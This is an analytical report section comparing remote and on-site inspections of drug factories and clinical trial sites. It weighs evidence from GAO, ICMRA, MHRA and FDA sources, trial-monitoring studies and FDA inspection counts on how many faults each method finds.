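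ICMRA's members said they could not fully read body language on video or identify nervous and evasive behavior. Officials from two of the seven foreign regulators that GAO interviewed made the same complaint. This loss is probably the least certain, since nobody in these accounts tested how well inspectors judge honesty in person, and an employee may be nervous simply because an inspector is asking questions.

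Remote inspectors also lost informal conversation. Two MHRA inspectors, Wakelin-Smith and Vinter (2021), wrote in *Conduct of remote inspections* that once inspectors have access to staff and data, an inspection from the office proceeds much as it does on site, "minus the *ad hoc* face-to-face interactions". An inspector on site can stop a technician in a corridor and ask about a log entry, but a remote inspector generally needs to arrange a call, which lets managers know whom the inspector wants to question. ICMRA's members also found that information flowed less freely in online meetings, including those within their own teams.

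FDA investigators hesitated to add a live call to a records request because, FDA officials told GAO, the call would turn a mandatory review into one that the company could legally decline. The investigators often worked by email instead.

Getting the right documents was harder from a distance. All six industry groups that GAO interviewed said companies had struggled to understand what the FDA wanted, and three said companies might send large volumes of records in the hope of including it. Three of the 10 factory investigators complained about the volume, and three said they had received the wrong documents. Four of the 10, along with all six industry groups, thought a live conversation would make record reviews more efficient.

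Working through an interpreter makes spontaneous questions harder in any setting. ICMRA's members could not always get live translation when they worked remotely, though some did. Translation was also a problem on visits abroad before the pandemic. Of 18 FDA investigators who worked on foreign inspections, 14 told GAO that language barriers could be a challenge, and 11 were unsure whether they were getting accurate translations. One said that interpreters hired by the company were sometimes consultants who seemed to coach its staff during the inspection. Interviews in foreign factories could thus be unreliable even in person, so moving them to video may do less harm than it would at a site where everyone speaks the inspector's language.

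### Time to prepare

A site under remote assessment has time to prepare before the assessment starts and again each time an inspector asks for a document.

On a visit, an inspector can point to a binder on a shelf and read it within seconds. A remote inspector has to wait for someone to find the binder, scan the pages and upload them. Some of the clinical research investigators told GAO that this delay gives a site time to edit documents or create new ones before the FDA sees them. ICMRA reported that delays in producing documents or people had left inspectors uncertain about "interference or provenance", meaning whether someone had altered a record and where it came from. It added that such delays are not unique to remote work. Neither account reports a proven case of tampering.

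Altered records are harder to detect remotely when they are on paper. In a well-protected electronic system, the audit trail would show that someone changed a result the night before. A scan of a paper logbook has no such history, and the inspector cannot examine the ink or the binding, or see whether the neighboring pages look equally worn. ICMRA's members found that sites with extensive paper records were poorly suited to remote inspection.

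Remote inspectors can make up for what they cannot see in person by searching a site's systems themselves, but many sites were reluctant to let them. These sites offered instead to have an employee operate the system while the inspector gave directions. ICMRA's members accepted this if it did not harm the inspection, although it could be slow.

Some laboratories could not give inspectors direct remote access for technical reasons. Wakelin-Smith and Vinter had come across many instruments that were not connected to any network, let alone set up for outside access. Laboratories often kept procedures and training records in separate systems, and where they used paper, staff might have to scan equipment logbooks as well as study records. In such cases, inspectors could see the original data only with the help of the people they were inspecting. Even so, the two inspectors said they had not had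 significant trouble getting access to staff, data or documents.

A factory that is warned of an assessment can clean up and update its procedures or write new ones. Of the 18 investigators GAO interviewed in 2019, 14 saw disadvantages in announcing foreign inspections, and 12 said unannounced ones were generally better. They were talking about in-person inspections, so the problem long predates video tours. Remote assessments extended it to domestic factories, which were used to surprise visits.

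Preparation can hide some faults better than others. In a few weeks, a factory can repaint a wall or write a missing procedure, but moving badly designed pipework or teaching every worker a new routine would be much harder. An inspector on site might expose a procedure written the week before by asking the person at the machine to explain it. In a remote assessment, the site has had time to write the procedure and may also have time to brief the worker before the call. These two weaknesses reinforce each other, so listing them separately can understate their effect.

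Some investigators told GAO they could still find serious faults on an announced visit, for example by checking the time stamps on electronic records. Three also saw benefits in giving notice. Before an approval inspection, for instance, it lets the company gather the people and papers the investigator will need.

The FDA took a harder line in 2025, when it announced more surprise inspections abroad. It said that giving foreign companies weeks to prepare undermined the integrity of its oversight, and that it still found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones. Inspectors evidently can find serious deficiencies even when companies have had notice. But the comparison can't show how many they miss because of the notice, since foreign factories may have had more deficiencies to begin with.

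The FDA had an early chance to measure this when it cut the notice for drug inspections in India to one business day or less between January 2014 and August 2015. GAO reported that the FDA ended the initiative partly because it lacked a sufficient protocol and criteria for judging the results. One investigator told GAO in 2019 that the FDA had no data comparing announced and unannounced inspections.

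### Which sites are hardest to judge

ICMRA suggested that regulators consider a site's "observational complexity" before deciding whether to assess it remotely. This means how hard the site's activities would be to assess from a distance, given the purpose of the inspection. ICMRA ranked common activities roughly as follows.

| Observational complexity | Activities |
|---|---|
| High | Aseptic manufacturing; handling potent drugs with little dedicated equipment |
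| Fairly high | Biotechnology processes that must keep microbes to a low level; making active ingredients; making products from blood |
| Moderate | Simple packaging of medicines for trials; handling only non-potent drugs or a single product; sites dedicated to sterilizing finished products |
| Lower | Secondary packaging only, such as putting sealed packs into cartons |
| Very low | Offices of importers that contract out all their activities |

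In aseptic manufacturing, the company sterilizes the drug and its containers separately, then brings them together in a very clean room. No later step kills microbes that get in, so sterility depends heavily on how workers move and what they touch. A worker may lean over an open vial even though the batch record shows that the procedure was followed, and someone would have to be watching at the right moment and from the right angle to notice.

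In terminal sterilization, a company fills and seals the container, then sterilizes it with the product inside, often with heat. The sterilizer records the temperature and time of each cycle. An inspector can read those records remotely, which probably explains the lower ranking.

Potent drugs rank high because a tiny residue on shared equipment can harm patients who take the next product, so the inspector has to judge how well the factory cleans its machines and controls its air. A factory that makes only one product has no other drug to contaminate. Workers who only put sealed packs into cartons do not normally touch the drug. An importer's office has no production to watch, so an inspector can do nearly the whole job by reading records and interviewing staff.

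The ranking combines how hard a fault is to see with how much harm it would do, and regulators may want to keep the two apart. A residue on shared equipment may be no harder to see when the drug is potent, but missing it is more dangerous. The ranking is also based on the members' judgment. ICMRA did not count how many faults inspectors missed at each kind of site, so regulators cannot use the table to determine how much worse remote review is for aseptic manufacturing than for packaging.

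The complexity of inspecting a site can also change with the inspection's purpose. For example, if a sterile-drug factory has promised to correct its faults, checking the corrections is very simple by ICMRA's standard when they are new entries in quality records, but highly complex when they are changes to how workers handle open vials.

Clinical trials were hard to inspect fully from a distance, even though most of their evidence is in files. ICMRA's members had success with electronic trial systems, such as the forms on which sites report patients' results. But an inspector also needs to compare those results with patients' medical records, and privacy law or hospital policy often prevented hospitals from sharing those records remotely. Many records were on paper, and hospital staff had little time to scan them during a pandemic. As of 2021, European regulators did not consider it feasible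 to remotely inspect the hospitals and clinics that treat trial patients.

Regulators did not always consider remote review suitable for some checks at clinics that give new drugs to people for the first time. ICMRA's list of these checks included inspecting emergency trolleys, testing call buttons and watching staff give doses or draw blood. For bioequivalence studies, the list also included checking the chain of custody, which is the record of who held each sample and when.

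### What inspectors could do as well or better

ICMRA reported that the documents inspectors saw remotely "generally did not differ" in content from what they would have seen on site. This applies to documents that inspectors knew to request, but an inspector in an archive can also open nearby folders they didn't ask for.

Inspectors could study complex data more closely when they worked remotely. Wakelin-Smith and Vinter pointed to the MHRA's own copies of laboratory software, which let inspectors analyze original measurements at the office. On site, this analysis could take up much of a visit.

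Remote work also made inspections abroad easier to schedule and let more inspectors join as observers, which helped with training. But trainees did not encounter the situations they would have to handle on site.

Seven of the 15 clinical research investigators told GAO that getting and reading documents remotely could take at least as long as an on-site inspection. ICMRA found that remote inspections spread over more days, though the inspection itself took about the same amount of time. FDA officials said that a remote assessment of a factory took about as long as an inspection, excluding travel, and that they preferred to spend that time on site.

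Inspectors still found serious faults when working remotely. Wakelin-Smith and Vinter said their team had made significant findings and considered remote inspection effective, especially for following up a specific issue or reviewing data. According to *MHRA GCP Inspector´s Experience during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, an article on a training provider's website, the MHRA's clinical trial inspectors found remote inspections very effective and had identified critical findings, the most serious grade. Neither source gives the number of serious faults that inspectors missed, so we cannot tell from them how remote inspection compares with a visit.

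Two of the FDA investigators GAO interviewed thought remote assessments could work well for institutional review boards, the committees that check whether research on people is ethical. An investigator inspecting a board usually needs a standard set of documents and can request them all at once, which avoids much of the back-and-forth.

Several regulators decided to keep remote assessments. Some members of the ICMRA group wanted to replace certain visits with remote or hybrid work, such as those to resolve a narrow concern or confirm that a site had corrected a fault. Others did not think this would fit their legal framework. Eglovitch (2023), in *Remote inspections are the new normal, say global regulators*, reported that remote inspections had become permanent tools at the WHO and the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines by March 2023. A regulator may reasonably keep a method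 that misses some faults if a site would otherwise not be inspected.

In a trade article, ACRP, the Association of Clinical Research Professionals, went further and told readers that ICMRA had found "no notable differences in inspection results" between remote and in-person inspections. ICMRA's paper makes no such comparison. It gives no count of faults for either method and describes no sites that inspectors examined both ways. The EMA (2021), in its summary, called remote inspections useful but unable to fully replace visits, and did not mention equal results. The mistake may have come from ICMRA's remark that the documents generally did not differ, but two inspectors can read identical documents and still find different faults if only one of them can walk through the factory.

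## Pilots and controlled comparisons of remote and on-site review

A regulator could measure how much remote review misses by having two teams examine the same sites, one remotely and one in person. Neither the teams nor the site would see the other team's findings until both reviews were finished. Otherwise, the site might correct faults found by the first team before the second team looked. Half the sites, chosen at random, would have the in-person visit first, so that any practice staff gained from the first review would help both methods equally. Inspectors who found an immediate danger to patients would have to report it at once, so the comparison would lose a few of its worst sites.

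### What a paired comparison would measure

Suppose the two teams examine 100 factories, 30 of which have one serious fault each. The visiting team finds 24 of these faults. The remote team finds 15, including 12 that the visiting team also finds.

| | Visit finds the fault | Visit misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote review finds it | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Remote review misses it | 12 | 3 | 15 |
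| Total | 24 | 6 | 30 |

Visits found 80 percent of the 30 faults, and remote review found 50 percent. A regulator that replaced visits with remote review would miss the 12 faults that only the visitors found, but would find the 3 that only the remote team found. If it used both methods everywhere, it would find 27.

In a real study, the regulator would not know that there were 30 faults, but it could estimate the total with a method that ecologists use to count animals by trapping them twice. The remote team found 12 of the 24 faults that the visitors found. If it was equally likely to find a fault whether or not the visitors found it, this suggests that it finds half of all faults. It found 15 in total, so there should be about 30 (24 × 15 ÷ 12).

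The estimate is too low when a site hides a fault from both teams. If another 10 factories had forged their records so well that neither team noticed, both lists would be unchanged and the estimate would still be 30. In that case, the true detection rates would be 60 percent for visits and 37.5 percent for remote review.

The study would also have to be large. When remote review finds 12 of 24 faults, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 29 to 71 percent. To narrow that to ten points either way, the regulator would need to examine about 400 factories twice.

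### How selection can mislead

Comparing how often remote reviews and visits find faults in ordinary use is much cheaper, but the result depends on which sites get which kind of review. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 sites remotely, 10 of which are faulty, and visits 100 others, 30 of which are faulty. If remote review again detects 50 percent of faulty sites and visits detect 80 percent, remote review finds faults at 5 sites and visits find them at 24. Visits then look almost five times as good at finding faults, when they are 1.6 times as good.

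If the regulator instead sent inspectors to the better sites, remote review would find faults at 15 percent of sites and visits at only 8 percent, making the weaker method look nearly twice as effective. The FDA did not use video for sites it had serious doubts about, so its figures are more likely to exaggerate the advantage of visits than to understate it.

If a regulator randomly assigns sites to remote or on-site review, the two groups should have about the same share of faulty sites, so the regulator can compare their finding rates directly. Each site needs only one review, but the regulator will not learn which particular faults the remote team missed.

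### A warehouse pilot and a headset pilot

In November 2020, QUAMED, an alliance of nonprofit organizations that buy medicines, tried remote assessment on four distributors, companies that store and ship medicines. All were in one low- or middle-income country that was hard to reach during the pandemic. Bourasseau, Lavergne and Ravinetto (2021) report in *Assessments of the quality systems of pharmaceutical distributors* that a single expert ran all four assessments by video, each with a trained helper on site. The two helpers, a pharmacist and a logistics manager, had no ties to the companies. They pointed the camera where the expert asked, translated, and checked documents in person.

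The expert reviewed 12 activities at each distributor and scored the information on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages were 3.9 for completeness (whether the standard questions were answered), 3.1 for clarity and 3.2 for accuracy. The accuracy score reflected how reliable the information seemed to the expert, and nobody checked it against the facts, so a distributor that gave a confident false answer could have scored well.

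Activities that the expert had to see on camera scored 10.1 out of 12, almost as high as the 10.4 for those the expert could judge from documents. The expert could rate only what the camera showed, so these scores are consistent with inspectors' complaints about narrow camera angles. The lowest scores were for transport, checks on incoming goods and the handling of products that failed to meet requirements. The internet connection was also poor, particularly in the warehouses.

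The researchers had planned to compare the results with earlier on-site audits. They could not, because only two of the four distributors had been audited on site and the auditors had recorded their findings with different tools. No second expert checked the scores. Bourasseau and colleagues thought the method good enough for temporary decisions about licensing or buying, but regarded on-site visits as the gold standard. They called for further research in which assessors examine the same distributor both remotely and on site.

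In March 2022, two former FDA investigators carried out a one-day mock inspection of a generic-drug factory in Ohio, wearing headsets that broadcast what they saw. Officials from the WHO and from regulators in South Africa, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Uganda watched from their own offices and could ask questions or direct the wearer to look at something. Baker, Cathey and Auclair (2023), in *Evaluation of a Pilot*, reported that the picture was clear on a strong Wi-Fi connection and poor on a mobile hotspot. Three of the five observers who answered a survey found the headset useful. They also complained about the Wi-Fi, the short battery life and the amount of training the wearer needed. Documents were hard to read through the headset, so the researchers recommended requesting copies beforehand.

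The conditions were favorable because the factory had hosted a virtual audit before and had tested its internet connection, and the two investigators co-wrote the paper. The observers took notes as they would on a real inspection, but the published results do not compare those notes with the on-site investigators' findings, so the pilot gives no detection rate.

It may matter who holds the camera. Several observers who had taken part in virtual audits where a company employee led the tour, sometimes with a phone, preferred to have an inspector on site. Baker and colleagues added that this arrangement might let remote observers join an unannounced inspection, because the company would not have to arrange the video. This is a hybrid inspection, since someone still has to travel to the factory.

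### The international hybrid pilot

In ICMRA's Collaborative Hybrid Inspection Pilot, one regulator led the factory inspection on site while another took part remotely and others observed (ICMRA, 2025). The pilot focused on companies' proposed changes to already approved drugs.

On-site and remote regulators agreed on the deficiencies, how serious they were and what should happen next, according to EMA's slides, *ICMRA Collaborative Hybrid Inspection Pilot (CHIP)*. They also handled unfavorable results the same way, by not allowing a factory to supply the participating regions until it had resolved the problem.

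The pilot tested whether regulators can share an inspection, and they apparently can, but its results don't show whether remote inspectors would find the same faults as inspectors on site. ICMRA (2023) instructed the remote team to follow the on-site team's procedures, and the goal was a single regulatory decision. The two teams saw the same inspection and discussed it as it went along, so a remote inspector could agree about a fault that only the colleague on site would have noticed. PMDA, Japan's drug regulator, reported that the participants had extended the pilot and widened its scope since July 2023.

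These inspections would be more informative if the remote inspectors wrote down their findings before hearing their on-site colleagues' conclusions. That would show how much inspectors miss over a video link when a fellow inspector controls the camera. They would probably miss more if factory staff were filming.

### Checking trial records from a distance

Baker and colleagues noted that regulators had run very few pilots of remote inspection before they adopted it. There is more controlled research on clinical trial monitoring, which is similar work. The company or university that sponsors a trial sends monitors to participating hospitals to check that staff follow the protocol and report their data correctly. Monitors spend much of their time on source data verification, comparing the data a hospital has reported with the patient's original records.

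Mealer, Kittelson and colleagues (2013), in *Remote Source Document Verification in Two National Clinical Trials Networks*, randomly assigned 32 patients at five US hospitals to remote or on-site verification. Monitors logged in to the hospitals' electronic records to verify the remote group's data. They could not find 14 of 2,965 values (0.5 percent) for the adult patients, but they found all 198 values for the children.

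Noticing an error in a record is harder than finding the record, and the paper's figures also allow a rough comparison of how often monitors noticed errors. Among adults, the original record differed from the reported value in 10.8 percent of the values checked remotely and 10.0 percent of those checked on site. Random assignment makes these figures fairly comparable, and they suggest that monitors noticed discrepancies about equally often either way. The children's figures differed more (13 of 198 remotely and 1 of 183 on site), but each group had only seven children, and one badly recorded patient could account for most of the gap. Monitors rechecked on site only the values they couldn't find, so the study can't show how many errors they overlooked in records they had already read.

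*Clinical trial monitoring effectiveness* (Yamada, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) compared a full on-site check in Japan with a remote check of only the most important data. *Appendix 3 Research Design and Context Detail for Included Quantitative Articles*, a summary of research on monitoring, describes this as a retrospective study of 11 patients at one site, in which the full on-site check added little. It also describes a study by Kim and colleagues (2021) of 74 patients with colorectal cancer, in which checking data against the original records revealed more problems than central monitoring had found. Central monitors look for errors in the data that hospitals send in, usually without seeing the records behind them. The two results are compatible if access to the original records matters more than the monitor's location.

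The Japanese group then ran a study close to the paired design. Yamada, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of remote risk-based monitoring and potential benefits*, followed eight patients in a trial for a blocked artery in the eye. Hospital staff photographed the relevant records with a tablet and uploaded them for a remote monitor. Other monitors checked the same patients on site, and the two sides did not share their findings. Afterwards the remote monitor visited the hospital and reviewed all the records.

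The trial had 973 critical data points, covering matters such as consent, eligibility and the main outcome, and 53 contained errors. Yamada and colleagues concluded that remote monitoring could detect all 53, as well as the two critical errors in how staff carried out the trial. A data manager who saw only the submitted data could have detected 19 of the 53.

The perfect score was close to guaranteed, because the researchers counted an error as "theoretically detectable" if it appeared in a document that staff had photographed, and they had chosen the documents to cover all the critical data. The score shows which records the remote monitor could see, but a monitor can still miss an error in a record they review. For less important data, where the photographs covered only about half the data points, remote monitoring could have caught errors in 1.4 percent of data points, compared with 2.5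 percent for on-site monitoring.

Staff took about 26 minutes to photograph the records for each patient visit. They were supposed to upload the photographs within two weeks, but the median delay was 80 days, partly because on-site monitoring was already under way and staff found the extra work a burden. All 1,237 photographs were legible. Staff failed to take another 29 that they should have taken, and the remote monitor noticed that 28 of these were missing. The monitor missed the other because it concerned an unscheduled patient visit, for which there was no reason to expect a record.

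The I-SPY COVID trial provided a much larger, unplanned comparison. It tested treatments on 1,111 patients with severe COVID-19 in the United States, and its organizers did no in-person monitoring during enrollment. They relied on a short daily checklist, automatic transfer of some hospital data and a committee of doctors who reviewed safety. After the trial closed, a federal funder asked for traditional verification, so monitors checked the data on 333 of the patients.

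*Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that the monitors' work led to changes in 1,234 of 340,532 data fields, or 0.36 percent. The recorded day of recovery changed for nine patients. Monitors also found two previously unrecorded adverse events, a heart attack and a case of gastrointestinal bleeding, which made up about 1 percent of the events recorded for the patients they checked. Doctors judged that the study drugs had caused neither. The trial's conclusions stayed the same. The checking took about 61,000 hours and cost $6.1 million.

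This is good evidence that a carefully designed trial can collect accurate data without visits. It is weaker evidence about sites in general, because the organizers had worked hard to prevent errors. Hospitals and monitors also chose which patients to check, so their records may have been tidier than the other patients' records.

### What central monitoring missed

Central monitoring is cheaper still, and sponsors often use it to decide which hospitals to visit. The TEMPER study, reported in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018), tested how well this works. Staff running three large cancer trials in Britain scored each hospital on warning signs such as late forms, unanswered queries and unusual numbers of serious side effects. Monitors then visited 42 high-scoring hospitals and 42 lower-scoring ones that had a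 similar number of patients and had been in the trial for a similar length of time.

At 37 of the 42 hospitals with warnings (88 percent), the monitors found at least one major or critical problem that the central staff hadn't known about. They found one at 34 of the 42 that had looked fine (81 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The central checks had barely distinguished good hospitals from bad ones.

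The major and critical findings varied widely in seriousness, however. About half were failures to renew patients' consent properly after the trial's information had changed, often because of a minor update about side effects. Without these, the figures drop to 86 and 60 percent. The monitors saw no sign of a problem that would undermine any of the three trials as a whole. But they found 25 serious or otherwise notable medical events that hospitals had never reported, and 12 unreported outcomes of the kind the trials were designed to count. A missing report is hard to notice from headquarters because the submitted data can look complete without it.

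Some of the same researchers later asked whether central staff could have caught these problems with better methods. In *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings*, Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2020) reviewed all 312 major and critical findings, proposed new checks or changes in procedure, and asked trial staff which of these were feasible. They concluded that central processes could in theory have prevented or identified 306 of the findings. More than half were consent failures that a simple log could have addressed.

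They described this as a best case, and it relies heavily on hindsight, since it is much easier to design a check for a fault after a visitor has found it. Some of the most useful ideas, such as giving sponsors access to hospitals' electronic records, also faced privacy rules and practical obstacles. Still, the exercise suggests that central staff missed many of these problems because nobody had asked hospitals for the right information, which is easier to fix than a fault visible only on site.

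Central monitoring did better in a smaller study. Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues (2015), in *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits*, used statistics to pick out 12 sites with unusual data. A senior monitor visited these and 9 comparison sites, and found problems at 11 of the 12 and 2 of the 9. Many of the problems were minor signs of sloppy practice. The study covered only 21 sites, so it doesn't outweigh TEMPER, but it suggests that how well central monitoring finds problem sites depends on what staff look for.

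The best estimate of what on-site visits add comes from START, an international trial of when to begin HIV treatment. Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues (2020, *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial*) randomly assigned 99 of the trial's sites to annual monitoring visits and 97 to no visits. All the sites had central monitoring, and local staff checked their own site's work twice a year.

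Monitoring found serious problems, such as consent violations or late reports of important medical events, for 134 of 2,107 participants (6.4 percent) at the visited sites and 85 of 2,264 (3.8 percent) at the others. Because sites were assigned to visits at random, both groups probably had similar numbers of problems to begin with. On that assumption, checks without visits found about 60 percent as many problems as checks with them, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 90 percent. It could also be lower than estimated, since regular visits may have made staff more careful and left fewer problems to find.

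The gap was widest for the enrollment of ineligible people. The odds of finding such an error were about 12 times higher with visits, though there were few cases and the confidence interval ran from 1.8 to 85. Wyman Engen and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the visits had been of limited value to START, given the kinds of problems they uncovered and a cost of more than $2 million. That is a reasonable judgment for a sponsor, which mainly needs to know whether its overall result is right, but a regulator deciding whether to trust a particular site has more reason to care about the missing two-fifths.

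Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, searched for studies published up to March 2021 that compared ways to monitor trials. Its review, *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, includes only eight, and only one of these, the pilot by Mealer and colleagues, compared remote with on-site source data verification. The reviewers were moderately confident that risk-based monitoring, which concentrates on the most important data and risks, is no worse than extensive on-site monitoring at catching serious problems. Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in the ADAMON study, which assigned sites at random (*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, 2017). These results mainly concern how much monitors need to check, and a sponsor could adopt risk-based monitoring and still do all of it in person.

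Other research on remote monitoring measures its cost. *Reducing Clinical Trial Monitoring Resources and Costs With Remote Monitoring* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 201 trials at a cancer hospital in Beijing. Monitors who combined remote and on-site work spent 46 percent less on travel, meals and lodging per monitoring visit than those who worked only on site. The paper concludes that this approach ensures timely detection of problems, but it compared cost, time and workload, not the number of problems that monitors found.

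### Why a factory may be harder to check than a trial site

A sponsor's monitor and a hospital mostly both want a trial with usable data. Hospital staff who have made an error lose little if the monitor finds it, and staff in the Japanese study photographed their own records so that the monitor could check them for errors. A factory, however, may lose its certificate or its access to a market if an inspector finds a serious fault. Some factories would cooperate anyway, but a regulator has to plan for those that would not.

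Source data verification is also designed to catch honest mistakes. If a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure as 150 but types 105 into the trial's database, a monitor can see that the entry doesn't match the original record. Someone who wanted to deceive the monitor would change both. A monitor comparing the two records, whether remotely or on site, could therefore find nearly every typing error and still miss a forgery. The START study doesn't show which method is better at catching fraud, because monitors found no fraud in either group.

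In the Japanese study, staff apparently forgot to upload a photograph of the record of an unscheduled visit. But a factory that wanted to hide a failed batch could leave out the batch's record on purpose, and an inspector who did not know about the batch would not ask for the record.

Hospitals are also easier to check than drug factories, whose own staff write nearly all the production records. Nurses, laboratories and pharmacists record much of a patient's care for reasons unrelated to the trial, and many of them would have to cooperate to falsify those records.

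For these reasons, the detection rates from trial monitoring probably overstate what reviewers would find at a factory that is trying to conceal faults. It is less clear that the gap between remote and on-site review would be wider at such a factory, because visits would also find a smaller share of well-hidden faults, especially if the factory knew the inspectors were coming. Nobody has measured which method's detection rate would fall more.

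The trial studies also provide little information about faults that can be detected only by watching them happen. *Adapting international clinical trials during COVID-19 and beyond* (2023), an account by a trial team based in Australia, describes how the team moved most of its monitoring online by having sites scan and upload their paper records. The team found it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to replace on-site observation of staff carrying out procedures, and it recruited monitors based closer to the sites.

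## What the regulators' own counts show

If remote assessments found far fewer faults than inspections of similar sites, regulators might see the gap in their own statistics, without a controlled study. The FDA's published data show how often it worked remotely and at what kinds of site. But the agency did not grade the results of its remote assessments of clinical trials during the pandemic, so there is little from those years to compare with inspection results.

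### Remote work in clinical research

From the start of fiscal 2020 to March 1, 2023, the FDA carried out 321 remote assessments of clinical research, according to GAO. Of these, 262 concerned bioequivalence studies, and the other 59 covered physicians running trials, drug companies and contract research organizations.

| Fiscal year | Bioequivalence, remote | Bioequivalence, inspections | Other research, remote | Other research, inspections |
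|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 41 | 126 | 12 | 415 |
| 2021 | 78 | 27 | 40 | 450 |
| 2022 | 92 | 75 | 7 | 462 |
| 2023 (to March 1) | 51 | 61 | 0 | 244 |

In fiscal 2021, the FDA assessed bioequivalence studies remotely almost three times as often as it inspected them in person. Officials told GAO that many of these inspections supported generic drugs and did not count as mission-critical, so the agency used remote assessments instead. It treated many trials of new drugs as mission-critical and kept visiting those sites. The FDA's experience of remote review in clinical research therefore comes mostly from the clinics and laboratories that test generics, and provides little evidence about hospitals.

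The FDA used remote assessments and other alternatives to inspection to evaluate bioequivalence or laboratory studies for 285 drugs and to approve four applications for brand-name drugs.

### Why the FDA's totals differ

*The Future of GCP Inspections* (Sellers, Adams and Mead, 2024), a set of slides by two FDA officials and a British inspector, counts 72 remote GCP assessments for fiscal 2020 and 2021. This is much lower than GAO's 321, mainly because it leaves out bioequivalence studies and stops in September 2021. The two counts still differ when limited to the same two years and the same kinds of site. A third count, in the FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics*, differs from both.

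| Remote assessments of trial physicians, sponsors and contract research organizations | Fiscal 2020 | Fiscal 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| Sellers and colleagues | 39 | 33 | 72 |
| FDA metrics | 21 | 46 | 67 |

Late record-keeping probably explains much of the difference for 2020. GAO relied on the FDA's tracking data, and the FDA did not start tracking its bioresearch investigators' remote assessments until August 31, 2020, a month before the fiscal year ended. Sellers heads the branch that reviews trial inspections for drug applications, and that branch may have kept its own list from the start.

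The counts also differ in scope. Sellers and colleagues include only assessments that supported applications for new drugs and biologics. The FDA's metrics cover all six of its product centers, including those for medical devices and veterinary medicine, and assign each assessment to the year staff carried it out. An assessment that one office requested in September and another completed in November could be counted in different years. None of the three documents reconciles the totals, so any rate calculated from them could be off by 25 percent or more.

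### How much each assessment covered

Sellers and colleagues also compare the scope of the FDA's pandemic assessments with that of its inspections. Only 5 percent of the remote assessments were comprehensive and the rest were limited, whereas 97 percent of the inspections were comprehensive. The slides don't define either term or give the number of assessments behind the percentages.

In fiscal 2021 the FDA made 451 GCP inspections for drug applications, compared with an average of 481 a year before the pandemic. Adding the 33 remote assessments brings the total to 484, slightly above the earlier average. But if nearly all of the 33 were limited, the agency checked less than it would have with 484 inspections.

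Limited scope also reduces the detection rate, however good the video is. If a remote assessment covers half of what a full inspection would, faults are spread evenly, and reviewers find 80 percent of the faults in the half they examine, they find 40 percent of the site's faults overall. A regulator could improve that figure by giving its reviewers more to examine, without sending anyone to the site. The FDA may also have wanted a limited check, for instance to answer one question about an application. The scope figures therefore show that remote assessments were not equivalent to inspections in practice, but they don't measure how well reviewers did on what they examined.

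The same slides include a chart titled "Resource Burn", which compares inspections with remote assessments on a scale from 0 to 0.35. The chart gives no unit and no values for the two bars, so it doesn't show whether remote work saves staff time. The best available figure is FDA officials' estimate that a remote assessment of a factory takes about as long as an inspection, excluding travel.

### The first grades for remote assessments

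The FDA's metrics for fiscal 2024 include grades for remote assessments. Reviewers recorded whether they noted any items of concern. The agency treats "no items noted" as equivalent to the inspection grade "no action indicated", and "items noted" to "voluntary action indicated". A third grade corresponds to "official action indicated", but no remote assessment received it that year. Since 2025 the FDA has used nearly the same names for remote assessment grades as for inspection grades.

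Reviewers noted items in 21 remote assessments of bioequivalence studies and none in 32, a rate of about 40 percent. (The FDA gives the total as 51, but the two figures add up to 53.) In the same year, 64 of 137 bioequivalence inspections, or 47 percent, were classified as voluntary or official action indicated.

This is the closest thing to an official comparison of outcomes, and remote review appears to have done nearly as well as inspection. But the samples are small, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap is wide, running from about 9 points in favor of remote assessments to 23 points in favor of inspections.

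The two groups of sites also differed. All 48 of the FDA's remote bioequivalence assessments in fiscal 2024 covered the laboratories that measure the drug in blood samples. Inspections also covered the clinics that gave volunteers the drug, where different problems arise. As in the worked example of selection, the FDA's choice of which sites to visit could also produce a gap or hide one.

The inspection rate is a poor benchmark because it nearly doubled in a year, and nobody knows whether the laboratories got worse or the FDA picked different ones. In fiscal 2023, only 33 of 133 bioequivalence inspections, or 25 percent, were classified as voluntary or official action indicated. Compared with that year's inspections, remote assessments would look much better at finding faults.

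Institutional review boards might give a cleaner comparison, because inspecting one mostly means reading documents. In 2023 the FDA began a pilot of remote assessments for routine checks of these boards, completing 28 that fiscal year and 17 the next. Of the 12 it had graded in fiscal 2024, one (8 percent) had items noted. Of 86 inspections of boards, 8 (9 percent) led to voluntary or official action. The rates are almost identical, but with only one remote finding, this could easily be chance.

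### The seven-year study of trial inspections

The FDA's largest study of inspection results, *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025), covers 2,836 routine GCP inspections that supported drug applications from 2017 to 2023. It excludes remote assessments because they do not legally count as inspections and because the agency did not classify their outcomes during those years.

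The share of inspections that ended with a Form FDA 483 fell by more than half.

| Calendar year | Inspections | With a Form FDA 483 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 527 | 124 | 23.5% |
| 2018 | 465 | 89 | 19.1% |
| 2019 | 461 | 90 | 19.5% |
| 2020 | 284 | 44 | 15.5% |
| 2021 | 350 | 64 | 18.3% |
| 2022 | 346 | 43 | 12.4% |
| 2023 | 403 | 42 | 10.4% |

Every inspection in the table took place on site. The rate had already fallen by 2019, and it was lowest in 2022 and 2023, when investigators were travelling again. The fall therefore doesn't show that remote methods made the FDA less observant, or that trials did fine with less supervision.

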